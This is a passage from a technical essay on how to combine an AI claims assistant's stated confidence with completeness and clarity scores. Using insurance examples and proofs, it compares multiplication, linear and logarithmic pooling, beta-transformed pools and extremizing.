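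For example, an insurer's assistant states a confidence of 0.90 for each of 1,000 claims and is right on 900 of them. It is right on 760 of the 800 claims with complete files (95%) and 140 of the 200 with something missing (70%). An insurer that knows which files are complete should therefore raise the score to 0.95 for the first group and lower it to 0.70 for the second. Multiplying by a discount of 0.78 lowers the score for incomplete files to about 0.70, but a discount can't raise the score for complete files, which stays at 0.90. The average score therefore falls to 0.86, although the assistant is right on 90% of the claims. The original 0.90 was already calibrated across both groups, so lowering the score for incomplete files requires raising it for complete ones to keep the average correct.

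This is another form of the coherence condition from the previous section. Among all cases with stated confidence *C*, a correct formula must average *C*. The product averages *C* × E[*F* | *C*], so the factor *F* must average exactly 1. If *F* never exceeds 1, it can average 1 only if it always equals 1, and then multiplying by it leaves *C* unchanged.

Multiplying also fails when both scores are calibrated. In the earlier table of 100 claims, 30 had a score of 0.80 from both sources. The product for these claims is 0.64, but 28 of the 30 recommendations were right. Among all 50 claims where the first score was 0.80, the products average 0.51, although 80% of the recommendations were right. Two independent reasons to trust a recommendation should make it more trustworthy than either does alone, but the product of two scores between 0 and 1 is always lower than both.

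The proof and the chain rule are consistent because they use different kinds of confidence. In the chain rule, 0.90 is the accuracy on complete, clear claims, which is too high for claims in general and so needs reducing. In the proof, 0.90 is the accuracy on all claims for which the model says 0.90, including those with gaps. Asking the model "How likely is your recommendation to be right?" elicits the second kind. To get the first, the developer would have to ask for the probability that the recommendation would be right if the file were complete and had only one reading, then compare the answers with outcomes on complete, clear claims.

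### Overconfidence as a defence of discounting

Defenders of multiplying the scores can answer that stated confidence is usually too high in practice, so something has to lower it. A discount for missing information at least lowers it in cases with a known problem.

The premise is well supported. In one set of tests in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. The expected calibration error was 0.46, equal to the gap between those two figures, which is possible only if the agents were overconfident at practically every level of stated confidence.

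These figures also show that the discount is hard to pick. Reducing 77% to 31% takes a factor of 0.40, but by the end of the task the agents' average confidence had dropped to 65%, which requires a factor of 0.47. The insurer's 0.72 would have left the score far too high at both points. That factor comes from a count of documents and a rating of ambiguity, and neither measures how overconfident the model is.

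Suppose the insurer's discount happens to be exactly large enough on average. The assistant states a confidence of 0.92 for every claim. Half the claims are complete and clear, with a factor of 1, and the other half have gaps that give a factor of 0.63.

| Claims | Stated confidence | Factor | Score | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and clear | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| With gaps | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
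| All | 0.92 | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The mean score now matches the overall accuracy. The expected calibration error falls from 0.17 to 0.12, the Brier score falls from 0.216 to 0.199, and the AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.57. A developer comparing the two versions on labelled claims would reasonably prefer the discounted one.

But an insurer that wants at most 15% of its automatic decisions to be wrong, and so sets a threshold of 0.85, would let the first half of the claims through and get 20% of them wrong. The discount didn't lower the scores of these claims because nothing was missing from them. The model was overconfident about them for some other reason, such as a dispute over liability that no document settles. The scores of the claims with gaps are too low, at 0.58 for recommendations that are right 70% of the time.

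The factors that would have worked are 0.80 / 0.92, or 0.87, for the complete claims and 0.70 / 0.92, or 0.76, for the others. The insurer could calculate them only from outcomes, which it could instead use to correct the stated confidence directly. The proof above would then apply to any further discount.

The second defence of multiplying is that a score that is too low does less harm than one that is too high. Layerup makes this the governing principle of its engine because a low score leads to a review, while an inflated one lets through a case that should have been stopped. That is a good reason to set a high threshold, which applies the same extra caution to every claim. A discount for incompleteness adds a lot of caution to claims with gaps and none to complete ones, regardless of where the errors are. An insurer that has already raised its threshold because errors are expensive would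 also be applying the same caution twice.

### Adding another factor

Products shrink as factors accumulate. If every check gives 0.90, the score depends only on how many checks there are:

| Factors of 0.90 | Product |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.53 |

With a threshold of 0.75, a claim that scores 0.90 on each of two checks passes, but it fails if the insurer adds a third check and the claim scores 0.90 on that too. With six checks, a claim would need to average about 0.95 per check to pass.

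In a real chain of steps, this decline is correct. A process with six steps, each of which works 90% of the time after the earlier ones have worked, succeeds only 53% of the time. But the designer chooses how many checks to run on a claim. An engineer might split the completeness score into one score for documents and one for form fields to make the dashboard easier to read. If both new scores are 0.90 where the single score was 0.90, every product falls by a tenth, although the claims and recommendations haven't changed. The insurer would have to find a new threshold after each such change.

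Taking the geometric mean of the factors stops the score from falling simply because there are more of them. For the claim in the example it gives 0.648^(1/3), or 0.87, and six factors of 0.90 give 0.90. But the chain rule multiplies probabilities without taking a root, so the one argument for reading the result as a probability no longer applies. The geometric mean also changes the decision, since 0.87 is well above the threshold.

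### The unassigned 0.28

If the recommendation to pay has a probability of 0.90 of being right, refusal has a probability of 0.10. Completeness and clarity describe the claim, so the same discount of 0.72 applies to both answers:

0.90 × 0.72 = 0.648

0.10 × 0.72 = 0.072

The two scores add up to 0.72, but they should add up to 1 because one of the two answers must be right. This makes them incoherent by the standard of the previous section.

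The 0.28 that multiplies the residual accuracy in the chain rule is the probability that the file is incomplete or the claim ambiguous. The product of the scores leaves it out. If the residual accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that payment is right lies between 0.648 and 0.928. Dempster–Shafer theory, a framework for reasoning with incomplete evidence, produces such ranges by letting a source leave part of its belief uncommitted, which gives a lower and an upper probability. For decisions, one convention splits the uncommitted part equally between the answers, which here gives 0.648 + 0.14, or 0.788. Tammet and colleagues caution that the ends of the range are bounds and should not be used as the decision probability.

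The product is therefore the lowest value the probability could have if the first three conditions of the chain rule hold. An insurer might automate only the claims whose lower bound clears the threshold. It should then expect the automated recommendations to be right more often than their scores suggest, and it should not describe a score of 0.648 as a 65% chance.

Dividing each discounted number by their total makes them sum to 1 again, but it also returns them to 0.90 and 0.10, which undoes the discount. To avoid this, a discount has to lower one answer's number and raise the other's. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, use such a discount for pairs of models that debate a question and partly repeat each other's evidence. They multiply the combined log odds by a constant between 0 and 1, fitted to labelled cases. A constant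 of 0.5 would turn odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, so 0.90 and 0.10 would become 0.75 and 0.25. Because every case gets the same constant, the ranking of the cases does not change.

### Multiplying uncertainties

Experiments that report success with multiplication may have multiplied something else. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine two signals about a model's answer. One is the model's uncertainty according to its token probabilities, such as the negative logarithm of the probability of the answer. The other is inconsistency: they sample further answers to the same question, have a separate model rate from 0 to 1 how similar each is in meaning to the answer under assessment, and average one minus the similarity. The combined score is

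uncertainty × inconsistency

This score is a product of uncertainties, so a high value means that the answer is doubtful. If any one uncertainty is low, the product is low, so one good signal is enough to trust the answer. The insurer multiplies degrees of confidence instead, which means that a single low factor is enough to escalate a case.

Take two answers with two signals each, and let uncertainty be one minus confidence:

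| | Confidences | Product of confidences | Product of uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 |
| Answer B | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 |

Multiplying the confidences ranks B as more trustworthy, but multiplying the uncertainties ranks A first. For the insurer's claim, the uncertainties multiply to 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.002. Subtracting that from one gives 0.998, which is above any threshold the insurer is likely to set.

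A product of uncertainties can also be a probability. If an answer is right whenever at least one of two independent routes works, the product is the probability that both fail and the answer is wrong. Suppose a question-answering system can take an answer from its documents, which contain it with probability 0.80, or from the model's training, which supplies it with probability 0.45. The probability of a right answer is then 1 − 0.20 × 0.55, or 0.89. If 0.45 is instead the residual accuracy, meaning the model's accuracy when the documents lack the answer, the chain rule gives the same result: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.45. Multiplying uncertainties is appropriate when requirements can substitute for each other, whereas a task in which every requirement is essential calls for multiplying confidences. A claims file has some of both, since a repair invoice might replace a missing estimate but not the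 policy.

Vashurin and colleagues tested their product on question answering, translation and summarization with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured it by the prediction rejection ratio, counting only the first half of the rejections. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the combination added:

| Signal | Question answering | Translation | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
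| Probability of the answer | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Consistency | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Product of the uncertainties | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The gain is small for question answering and large for translation. On summaries, consistency was almost useless by itself but still improved the product.

They also tried adding the two uncertainties and concluded that multiplying them works better, because a sum gives too little weight to the interaction between the signals. Their results suggest a more mundane explanation. The next table shows the ratio, averaged over their seven datasets, for two versions of the token-based uncertainty: the negative log probability of the whole answer, and that value divided by the number of tokens.

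| Model | Whole answer, sum | Whole answer, product | Per token, sum | Per token, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The product is clearly better than the sum in the first version, which uses the raw negative log probability, and no better in the second, which divides it by the number of tokens. The raw value can be 20 or more for a long answer, while inconsistency never exceeds 1, so the raw value dominates the sum. Dividing by the number of tokens brings the two onto similar scales. A product avoids the problem because doubling one factor in every case doubles all the scores and leaves their order unchanged. This helps a designer whose signals come in different units and who has no labelled cases for setting weights.

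These results don't show whether the scores are calibrated. The prediction rejection ratio depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by a hundred would not change it. Some of the products are also above 1, so they can't be probabilities. The signals differ from the insurer's too, because both describe how sure the model is of its answer and neither reflects whether a document is missing. An insurer could use the method to decide which claims a reviewer should open first. To use it with a threshold of 0.75, or to find out whether its own product justifies that threshold, the insurer would need data on outcomes. It could use the data, for example, to fit a regression that estimates how much weight each factor should have.

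## Averaging the scores: the linear pool

If the insurer averages its three scores instead of multiplying them, the claim passes:

(0.90 + 0.80 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.867

The threshold is still 0.75, and the product of the same scores was 0.648, so whether a person sees this claim depends only on the choice of formula.

A linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average of several probabilities for the same event. The weights are positive and add up to 1:

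*q* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Stone (1961), in *The Opinion Pool*, looked for conditions under which a decision based on such an average is at least as good as the worst decision based on one of the individual opinions. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, call the equally weighted version the most popular way to combine experts' forecasts.

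The insurer's average is not a linear pool, because only the model's 0.90 is offered as a probability that the recommendation is right. The other two numbers are a share of documents and a rating, and averaging lets them make up for low confidence. If the file is complete and the claim has a single reading, both of those scores are 1, and a stated confidence of 0.25 is enough to reach the threshold:

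(0.25 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.75

The claim would go through without review, although the model puts the odds at three to one that its own recommendation is wrong.

Suppose the insurer averages the model's stated confidence and the agreement among repeated runs, two signals that concern whether the recommendation is right. It first recalibrates each signal by replacing every value with the share of recommendations that were right at that value. Both signals are then calibrated probabilities, but their average is not calibrated.

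### Why the average of calibrated scores is miscalibrated

With *Y* again 1 for a right recommendation and 0 for a wrong one, let *q* = *wp*₁ + (1 − *w*)*p*₂. Because *p*₁ is calibrated, *Y* averages *p*₁ among the cases with that score. Multiplying both by *p*₁ and averaging over all cases gives

E[*Yp*₁] = E[*p*₁²]

and the same is true of *p*₂. It follows that

E[*Yq*] = *w*E[*p*₁²] + (1 − *w*)E[*p*₂²]

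Squaring *q* and averaging gives

E[*q*²] = *w*²E[*p*₁²] + 2*w*(1 − *w*)E[*p*₁*p*₂] + (1 − *w*)²E[*p*₂²]

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

E[*Yq*] − E[*q*²] = *w*(1 − *w*)E[(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²]

If *q* were calibrated, the left side would be zero, just as E[*Yp*₁] − E[*p*₁²] is. But the right side is positive unless the two scores always agree or one has zero weight. So any average that gives weight to two different calibrated scores is miscalibrated.

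The sign shows the direction of the error. Since *Y* and *q* have the same mean, the left side is the covariance between *q* and *Y* − *q*. A positive covariance means that the average stays too close to the base rate, so recommendations with a high average tend to be right more often than the average indicates, and those with a low average less often.

This is easiest to see when one signal is useless. Suppose the recalibrated confidence is 0.95 for half the claims and 0.65 for the rest, and the completeness score is unrelated to accuracy. Recalibration then maps every completeness score to the base rate, 0.80, which is perfectly calibrated. Averaging the two signals gives 0.875 and 0.725 instead of the correct 0.95 and 0.65.

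Useful signals cause the same problem. Suppose the assistant makes recommendations on 1,000 claims and gets half of them right, and two signals each score every recommendation either 0.80 or 0.20. Each signal gives 0.80 to 80% of the right recommendations and to 20% of the wrong ones, so each is calibrated. Suppose also that the signals are independent given the outcome, so that within the right recommendations, and within the wrong ones, knowing one signal's score doesn't help predict the other's. Both signals then give 0.80 to 0.8 × 0.8 × 500 = 320 of the 500 right recommendations.

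| Signals | Claims | Average | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.80 | 340 | 0.80 | 320 | 0.94 |
| One of each | 320 | 0.50 | 160 | 0.50 |
| Both 0.20 | 340 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.06 |

The average is wrong for 680 of the 1,000 claims. An insurer that wanted at least 90% accuracy would send all of them to a person, including 340 on which the assistant is right 94% of the time.

Averaging still fails when the signals overlap more. In the last of the three arrangements of 100 claims in the section on coherence, 24 of 30 recommendations were right when both scores were 0.80, which matches the average. But when one score was 0.80 and the other 0.40, 80% of the recommendations were right, while the average was 0.60. The proof shows that averaging fails in every arrangement in which the scores sometimes differ.

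### How the result developed

Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera showed in 1995 that a weighted average cannot be a coherent formula for a yes-or-no event. In 2004 Hora proved a similar result for forecasts of a continuous quantity such as temperature, where each forecast is a whole distribution. He showed that if two different forecasts are calibrated, no mixture of them is. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, drew the practical conclusion that an average of event probabilities needs recalibrating even if every input is perfectly calibrated.

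In 2013, Gneiting and Ranjan proved one theorem that covers both events and quantities. It applies to any number of forecasts, assumes less than full calibration, and gives the direction of the error, which Hora's result did not. Their proof uses the fact that an average of several variables can't vary more than the most variable of them.

The size of the error depends on how much the inputs disagree. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, measures disagreement as a weighted sum over all pairs of inputs, which for a yes-or-no event comes to

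*D* = Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ(*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ)²

With two inputs, the average of *D* equals the right-hand side of the proof above. In the example with 1,000 claims, the signals differ by 0.60 on 32% of the claims, so the average is 0.25 × 0.32 × 0.60², or about 0.029.

Krüger proves that disagreement has two effects. In every case, it makes the Brier score of the average lower, and so better, than the mean score of the inputs by *D*. It also makes the average underconfident, so that its expected Brier score is better than its own values imply by twice the expected *D*. In the example, each signal has a Brier score of 0.160, and their average has 0.131. If the average's values of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20 were the true probabilities, its Brier score would be 0.189, which is 0.058 worse. Replacing those values with the observed shares of 0.94, 0.50 and 0.06 would lower the score to 0.118.

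So averaging can improve accuracy while damaging calibration, which helps reconcile this theory with the method's good record. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review five decades of research in *Forecast combinations* and report that plain averages often beat elaborate weighting schemes. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight average came third for yearly series. But most of that evidence is about the accuracy of single-number forecasts, such as next year's sales, and not about calibration.

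### Averaging overconfident scores

The proof assumes calibrated inputs, but language models' raw confidence is mostly too high. Averaging can help in that case, because its bias towards caution counteracts the overconfidence.

Suppose the two signals in the example now give 0.95 and 0.05 where they used to give 0.80 and 0.20, but are right no more often than before. Each signal is then off by 0.15 on every claim. When both give 0.95, the average is 0.95 and the recommendations are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, the average is 0.50 and half the recommendations are right. The average is almost perfectly calibrated, although neither signal is well calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this effect explains much of averaging's success in practice, where forecasts are often overconfident.

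The two errors cancel here only because the signals disagree on about a third of the claims. If the second signal repeated the first, the average would still be 0.95 for recommendations that are right 80% of the time. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* makes the same point about panels of forecasters, whose average remains overconfident when the members are overconfident and too similar.

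Averaging can give a language model's wrong answer a high score, because the model's stated confidence and the agreement among its runs can both be near the maximum for that answer. For example, a stated confidence of 0.95 and an agreement of 1.0 average to 0.975.

*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes dropping some forecasts before averaging to improve calibration. Dropping the lowest and highest makes an underconfident pool narrower, while dropping the moderate ones makes an overconfident pool wider. Trimmed pools could outperform the plain average on surveys of professional forecasters in the United States and Europe. But the method needs many forecasts, and an insurer with three scores would have only one left after dropping the highest and lowest.

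### The beta-transformed linear pool

A more direct remedy is to average first and correct the result afterwards. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a correction that takes two extra parameters:

1. Compute the weighted average *q* as before.
2. Pass *q* through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β.
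3. Choose the weights, α and β together so that the results fit past cases with known outcomes as well as possible.

If α and β are both 1, the curve is a straight line and the result is the plain average. If they are equal and above 1, the curve is S-shaped and moves every value away from 0.5. Equal values below 1 move everything towards 0.5, which suits an average that is still overconfident. With α = β = 3 the formula is

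10*q*³ − 15*q*⁴ + 6*q*⁵

This correction turns the example's averages of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20 into 0.942, 0.500 and 0.058. The true shares were 0.941, 0.500 and 0.059, so it repairs the calibration almost completely. It doesn't change the order of the claims, because the curve always rises.

Gneiting and Ranjan prove that a plain average, whatever its weights, is at least as spread out as the least spread-out of its inputs, so it can't correct inputs that are all too cautious. For continuous quantities, they show that a transformed average can produce any degree of spread.

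They tested it on three problems. The first was a simulation of three calibrated forecasters with both shared and private information. The second was forecasting the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport two days ahead, using eight runs of a weather model that started from different centres' data. The third was forecasting the daily return on the S&P 500 share index, using two statistical models. The table gives the average logarithmic score on new cases, where each score is the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and only scores in the same row can be meaningfully compared.

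| Problem | Best single forecast | Plain average, fitted weights | Beta-transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −1.992 | −1.922 | −1.886 |
| Temperature | −2.041 | −2.010 | −1.960 |
| Share index | 3.458 | 3.469 | 3.470 |

For temperature, the researchers fitted the parameters on 500 days and tested them on the next 559. The plain average beat all eight individual forecasts but was too wide, with a typical standard deviation of 2.15 degrees. The transformation, with α = β = 1.47, reduced this to 1.77 degrees. The researchers' measure of spread is 0.083 for a calibrated forecast and lower for one that is too wide. It was between 0.067 and 0.074 for the individual forecasts, 0.057 for their average and 0.072 after the transformation.

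The correction was hardly worth making for the share index. One model had 82% of the weight in the plain average, and the fitted α and β were 1.10 and 1.08, so the correction curve was nearly straight.

All three tests concern quantities, and a claim has only two outcomes, so the size of these gains is weak evidence of what an insurer would get. Gneiting and Ranjan's warning still applies, however. With few past cases, the plain average may be the better choice despite its faults, because it has fewer parameters to get wrong.

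### Extremizing and shared information

Extremizing means moving an average closer to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Forecasters had long done this because it worked, choosing the amount by trial and error. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016) explain why it works and how much to extremize.

In one of their examples, a basket holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. The probability that it is the two-headed coin is then 2/3. If two forecasters both saw that flip, each says 2/3, and 2/3 is also the best combined answer. If they saw separate flips of the same coin and both landed heads, each again says 2/3, but the best combined answer is 4/5, because a fair coin lands heads on both flips only a quarter of the time. The forecasters report the same numbers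 in both cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can be right in both.

Averaging makes sense if each forecaster has measured the same true probability with some random error, since averaging cancels errors. Satopää and colleagues argue that forecasters differ mainly because they have different information or use different parts of what they have. Two calibrated forecasters who give different probabilities cannot be using exactly the same information. Their evidence adds up, but averaging their probabilities does not account for this.

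To work out the amount, they model the relevant information as a large pool of small pieces, some for the event and some against. The event happens if the total is positive. Each of *N* forecasters sees a share δ of the pool, and any two of them have a fraction λ of their information in common. The probabilities first have to go onto a different scale, on which each one becomes the point of the standard normal curve with that much area to its left. On this scale 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.80 becomes 0.84. The best combination is the average on that scale times

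γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)λ)

Suppose two signals both say 0.80 and each reflects 30% of the relevant information:

| Information in common | Multiplier | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Half | 1.44 | 0.89 |
| None | 2.65 | 0.99 |

The multiplier also grows with the number of forecasters and with how much each one knows. Satopää and colleagues prove that, on any nontrivial problem, a small shift towards the extreme is more likely to improve the average on this scale than to worsen it, though it may not help in a particular case.

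They advise averaging the forecasts of people who work closely together and extremizing when people have studied separate sources. So an insurer should be careful about extremizing when combining stated confidence with agreement among runs, since both come from one model reading one file. A check against outside records is more like a separate source and could justify extremizing more. If the insurer only asks the same model for its confidence ten times, most of the variation is probably noise, and a plain average is reasonable.

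In the temperature forecasts, fitting the weights removed one of two overlapping runs. Both used data from the same American agency. One got the largest weight of the eight runs in the plain average, 0.39, and the other got zero. Gneiting and Ranjan attribute this to the close correlation between the two, which left the weaker one with no further information to add.

### The starting point for extremizing

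Extremizing usually means moving a probability away from 0.5. The model above assumes that the event has a 50% chance of being true before any evidence is considered. For an assistant that is right on 80% of claims, the starting probability is 0.80, so the usual correction can move the score in the wrong direction.

Suppose two calibrated signals each give 0.90 to half of 1,000 claims and 0.70 to the other half, and are again independent given the outcome. A score of 0.70 is evidence against a recommendation here because it is below the base rate of 0.80. About 266 claims get 0.70 from both signals, and only about 153 of those recommendations (58%) are right, so the average of 0.70 is too high. Extremizing it with the earlier beta curve (α = β = 3) would raise it to 0.84 and let all 266 claims through at the insurer's threshold of 0.75.

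The beta-transformed pool can avoid this mistake because unequal values of α and β move the point where the curve switches from lowering scores to raising them. The insurer has to fit α and β on its own claims and refit them if the base rate changes.

Even a well-fitted curve gives the same score to any two cases with the same average. For example, signals of 0.90 and 0.50 have the same average as two signals of 0.70. But if the base rate is 0.50 and the signals are independent given the outcome, the recommendation is right 90% of the time in the first case and 84% in the second. To treat these cases differently, the formula has to transform the individual scores before adding them.

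## Pooling in log odds: the logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool converts each score to log odds, takes a weighted average, and converts the result back to a probability *q*:

log odds(*q*) = *w*₁ log odds(*p*₁) + *w*₂ log odds(*p*₂) + … + *w*ₖ log odds(*p*ₖ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. With equal weights, scores of 0.90 and 0.50 have an average log odds of 1.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. Two scores of 0.70 give a pooled probability of 0.70. The linear pool gives 0.70 in both cases.

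The three scores for the insurer's claim have log odds of 2.20, 1.39 and 2.20. Their average is 1.93, which corresponds to a probability of 0.873. The linear pool gives a similar result, 0.867, because the two methods differ substantially only when the scores are far apart or near 0 or 1.

### A product for each answer

The logarithmic pool also multiplies, but it sets the product for "right" against the product for "wrong":

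right: 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.648

wrong: 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.002

With weights of one third, the pool takes the cube root of each product, which gives 0.865 and 0.126, and divides the first root by their sum to get 0.873. The plain product uses only the first line. Its value of 0.648 is 324 times the product for "wrong", even though it looks low. Each extra score of 0.90 lowers the plain product, whereas the logarithmic pool of any number of 0.90s is 0.90.

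If a claims file is complete, its completeness score is 1, the product for "wrong" is 0, and the pool gives 1 however low the model's confidence is. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, avoided zeros in his experiments by setting a minimum of 0.0001 for each probability. That would not solve the insurer's problem. With a stated confidence of 0.25 and the other two scores capped at 0.9999, the pool still gives 0.997, although the stated confidence implies that the recommendation is probably wrong.

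### Adding independent evidence

In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) treats log odds as units of evidence and asks why one would average evidence rather than add it. Bayes's theorem shows when adding is correct.

Let *O*₀ be the odds that a recommendation is right before anyone looks at the signals, which come from the base rate. Let *O*₁ be the odds given the first signal alone. Then

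*O*₁ = *O*₀ × *L*₁

where *L*₁ is the likelihood ratio: how many times more often this value of the signal occurs among right recommendations than among wrong ones. If the signals are independent given the outcome, their likelihood ratios multiply. For *n* signals,

*O* = *O*₀ × *L*₁ × … × *L*ₙ = (*O*₁ × … × *O*ₙ) / *O*₀ⁿ⁻¹

In log odds, this means adding the scores and subtracting the base rate *n* − 1 times, because every score already includes the base rate, which should count only once.

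The insurer's three scores have odds of 9, 4 and 9, and their product is 324. The result depends on the base rate:

| Base rate | Odds | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 324 / 1² = 324 | 0.997 |
| 0.75 | 324 / 3² = 36 | 0.973 |
| 0.90 | 324 / 9² = 4 | 0.80 |

At a base rate of 0.90, the two scores of 0.90 add no information and the score of 0.80 is evidence against the recommendation. Kahn remarks that descriptions of this rule often leave out the base-rate term. The omission is harmless only if the base rate is 0.50.

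The rule is exact for the 1,000 claims in the previous section whose two signals were independent given the outcome. Two scores of 0.80 have odds of 4 each, which multiply to 16, or a probability of 0.94. This matches the share of recommendations that were right. The rule also works where extremizing from 0.5 moved the probability in the wrong direction. With a base rate of 0.80, two scores of 0.70 combine to 0.58.

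### Inputs that are not probabilities of being right

For the insurer, 0.873, 0.997 and 0.973 can't be read as probabilities that the recommendation is right, because two of the three scores behind them aren't such probabilities. With a base rate of 0.75, the addition rule combines stated confidence and clarity into odds of 9 × 9 / 3 = 27, or a probability of 0.964. Including the completeness score raises this to 0.973 even though a document is missing, because the score of 0.80 is above the base rate and the formula therefore counts it as evidence in favour of the recommendation.

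The insurer would first have to recalibrate each score. Suppose recommendations are right 80% of the time when the model states 0.90, 70% of the time when four of five documents are present, and 76% of the time when the clarity score is 0.90. The odds are 4, 2.33 and 3.17, and at a base rate of 0.75 the rule gives

4 × 2.33 × 3.17 / 3² = 3.28

or a probability of 0.77. The missing document now counts against the recommendation, and the claim only just passes the threshold of 0.75.

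### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose two signals give 0.90 and 0.50, and then a fraud database returns a warning. These warnings are three times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones, so the warning divides the odds that the recommendation is right by 3. The software could update the pooled score, or update each signal and then pool them.

| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
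|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 0.75 becomes 0.50 | 0.75 and 0.25 give 0.50 |
| Linear pool | 0.70 becomes 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.25 give 0.50 |

A pooling method is externally Bayesian if updating on new evidence before pooling gives the same result as updating after. The logarithmic pool has this property, but the linear pool, which averages probabilities, does not. An insurer using the linear pool can therefore get a different score depending on whether its software applies the fraud check before or after pooling.

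The addition rule is also externally Bayesian, as long as the base rate is updated along with the signals. With a base rate of 0.50, the two signals combine to 0.90, and the warning lowers this to 0.75. If the warning is applied before combining, the signals become 0.75 and 0.25, the base rate becomes 0.25, and the rule again gives 0.75. If the base rate were left at 0.50, the result would be 0.50, because the warning would count twice.

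The linear pool has a different advantage when there are more than two outcomes. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, note that it is the only method that both returns the shared forecast when all sources agree and computes each event's pooled probability from only the sources' probabilities for that event. It therefore preserves marginal probabilities, so merging two outcomes before pooling gives the same answer as merging them afterwards.

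Merging outcomes before pooling can greatly change the probability that the logarithmic pool gives to another outcome. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives an example, applied here to an insurance claim that can end in full payment, part payment or refusal. One source gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and the other gives 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The logarithmic pool gives refusal 94.6%. If the insurer first merges the two kinds of payment, the pool gives refusal 49.98%, the same as each source. The linear pool gives 49.98% in both cases.

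Neyman and Roughgarden consider the answer of nearly 95% sensible, because one source has almost ruled out full payment and the other has almost ruled out part payment. Merging the outcomes discards that information. Still, splitting "wrong" into several kinds of error is likely to change the probability of "right" that the logarithmic pool gives.

### Scoring rules and pooling methods

The choice between the two pools is related to how an organisation scores forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden match each proper scoring rule with a pooling method. For a yes-or-no event, they take the difference between the score a forecaster gets if the event happens and the score if it doesn't. With the Brier score, counted as a negative penalty, a forecast of *p* has a difference of

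−(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 2*p* − 1

With the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, it is

ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*) = log odds(*p*)

The method averages these differences over the sources and finds the forecast whose difference equals that average. This gives the linear pool for the Brier score and the logarithmic pool for the logarithmic score.

They justify the match with a guarantee for a hypothetical intermediary, who receives the combined forecast's score and pays each source its own score times its weight. If two equally weighted sources give 0.90 and 0.50, the intermediary gains 0.11 under the logarithmic score with a combined forecast of 0.75, whether or not the event happens. With the linear pool's 0.70, it gains 0.29 if the event doesn't happen but only 0.04 if it does. No forecast other than 0.75 guarantees as large a gain. Under the Brier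 score, the linear pool guarantees the largest gain, which equals the disagreement term *D* from the previous section.

The guarantee compares the pool with a source picked at random according to the weights. It holds even if every source is badly calibrated, so it doesn't show whether the pool is calibrated.

### Trust in extreme scores

The logarithmic pool gives extreme forecasts more influence than the linear pool does. When one source forecasts 0.1% and another forecasts 50%, the logarithmic pool gives about 3% and the linear pool about 25%. Neyman and Roughgarden argue that this extra influence is right if the sources are calibrated, because a calibrated source needs strong evidence to forecast 0.1%, while a forecast of 50% gives no evidence either way. If the base rate is 50% and the sources are independent given the outcome, the correct answer is 0.1%, so the logarithmic pool's 3%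 is still too high.

Without calibration, the same behaviour is dangerous. Neyman and Roughgarden construct a case in which one extremely confident wrong forecast does more damage than any later success can make up for. They defend the assumption of calibration partly by citing research on neural networks trained with a proper loss. But such training doesn't teach a model to write accurate percentages in its replies unless its developer trains it on those percentages, as ConfTuner does. Pooling a stated 0.99 from a model as overconfident as Gemma 3 4B with an uninformative 0.50 gives 0.91.

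### When the logarithmic pool is coherent

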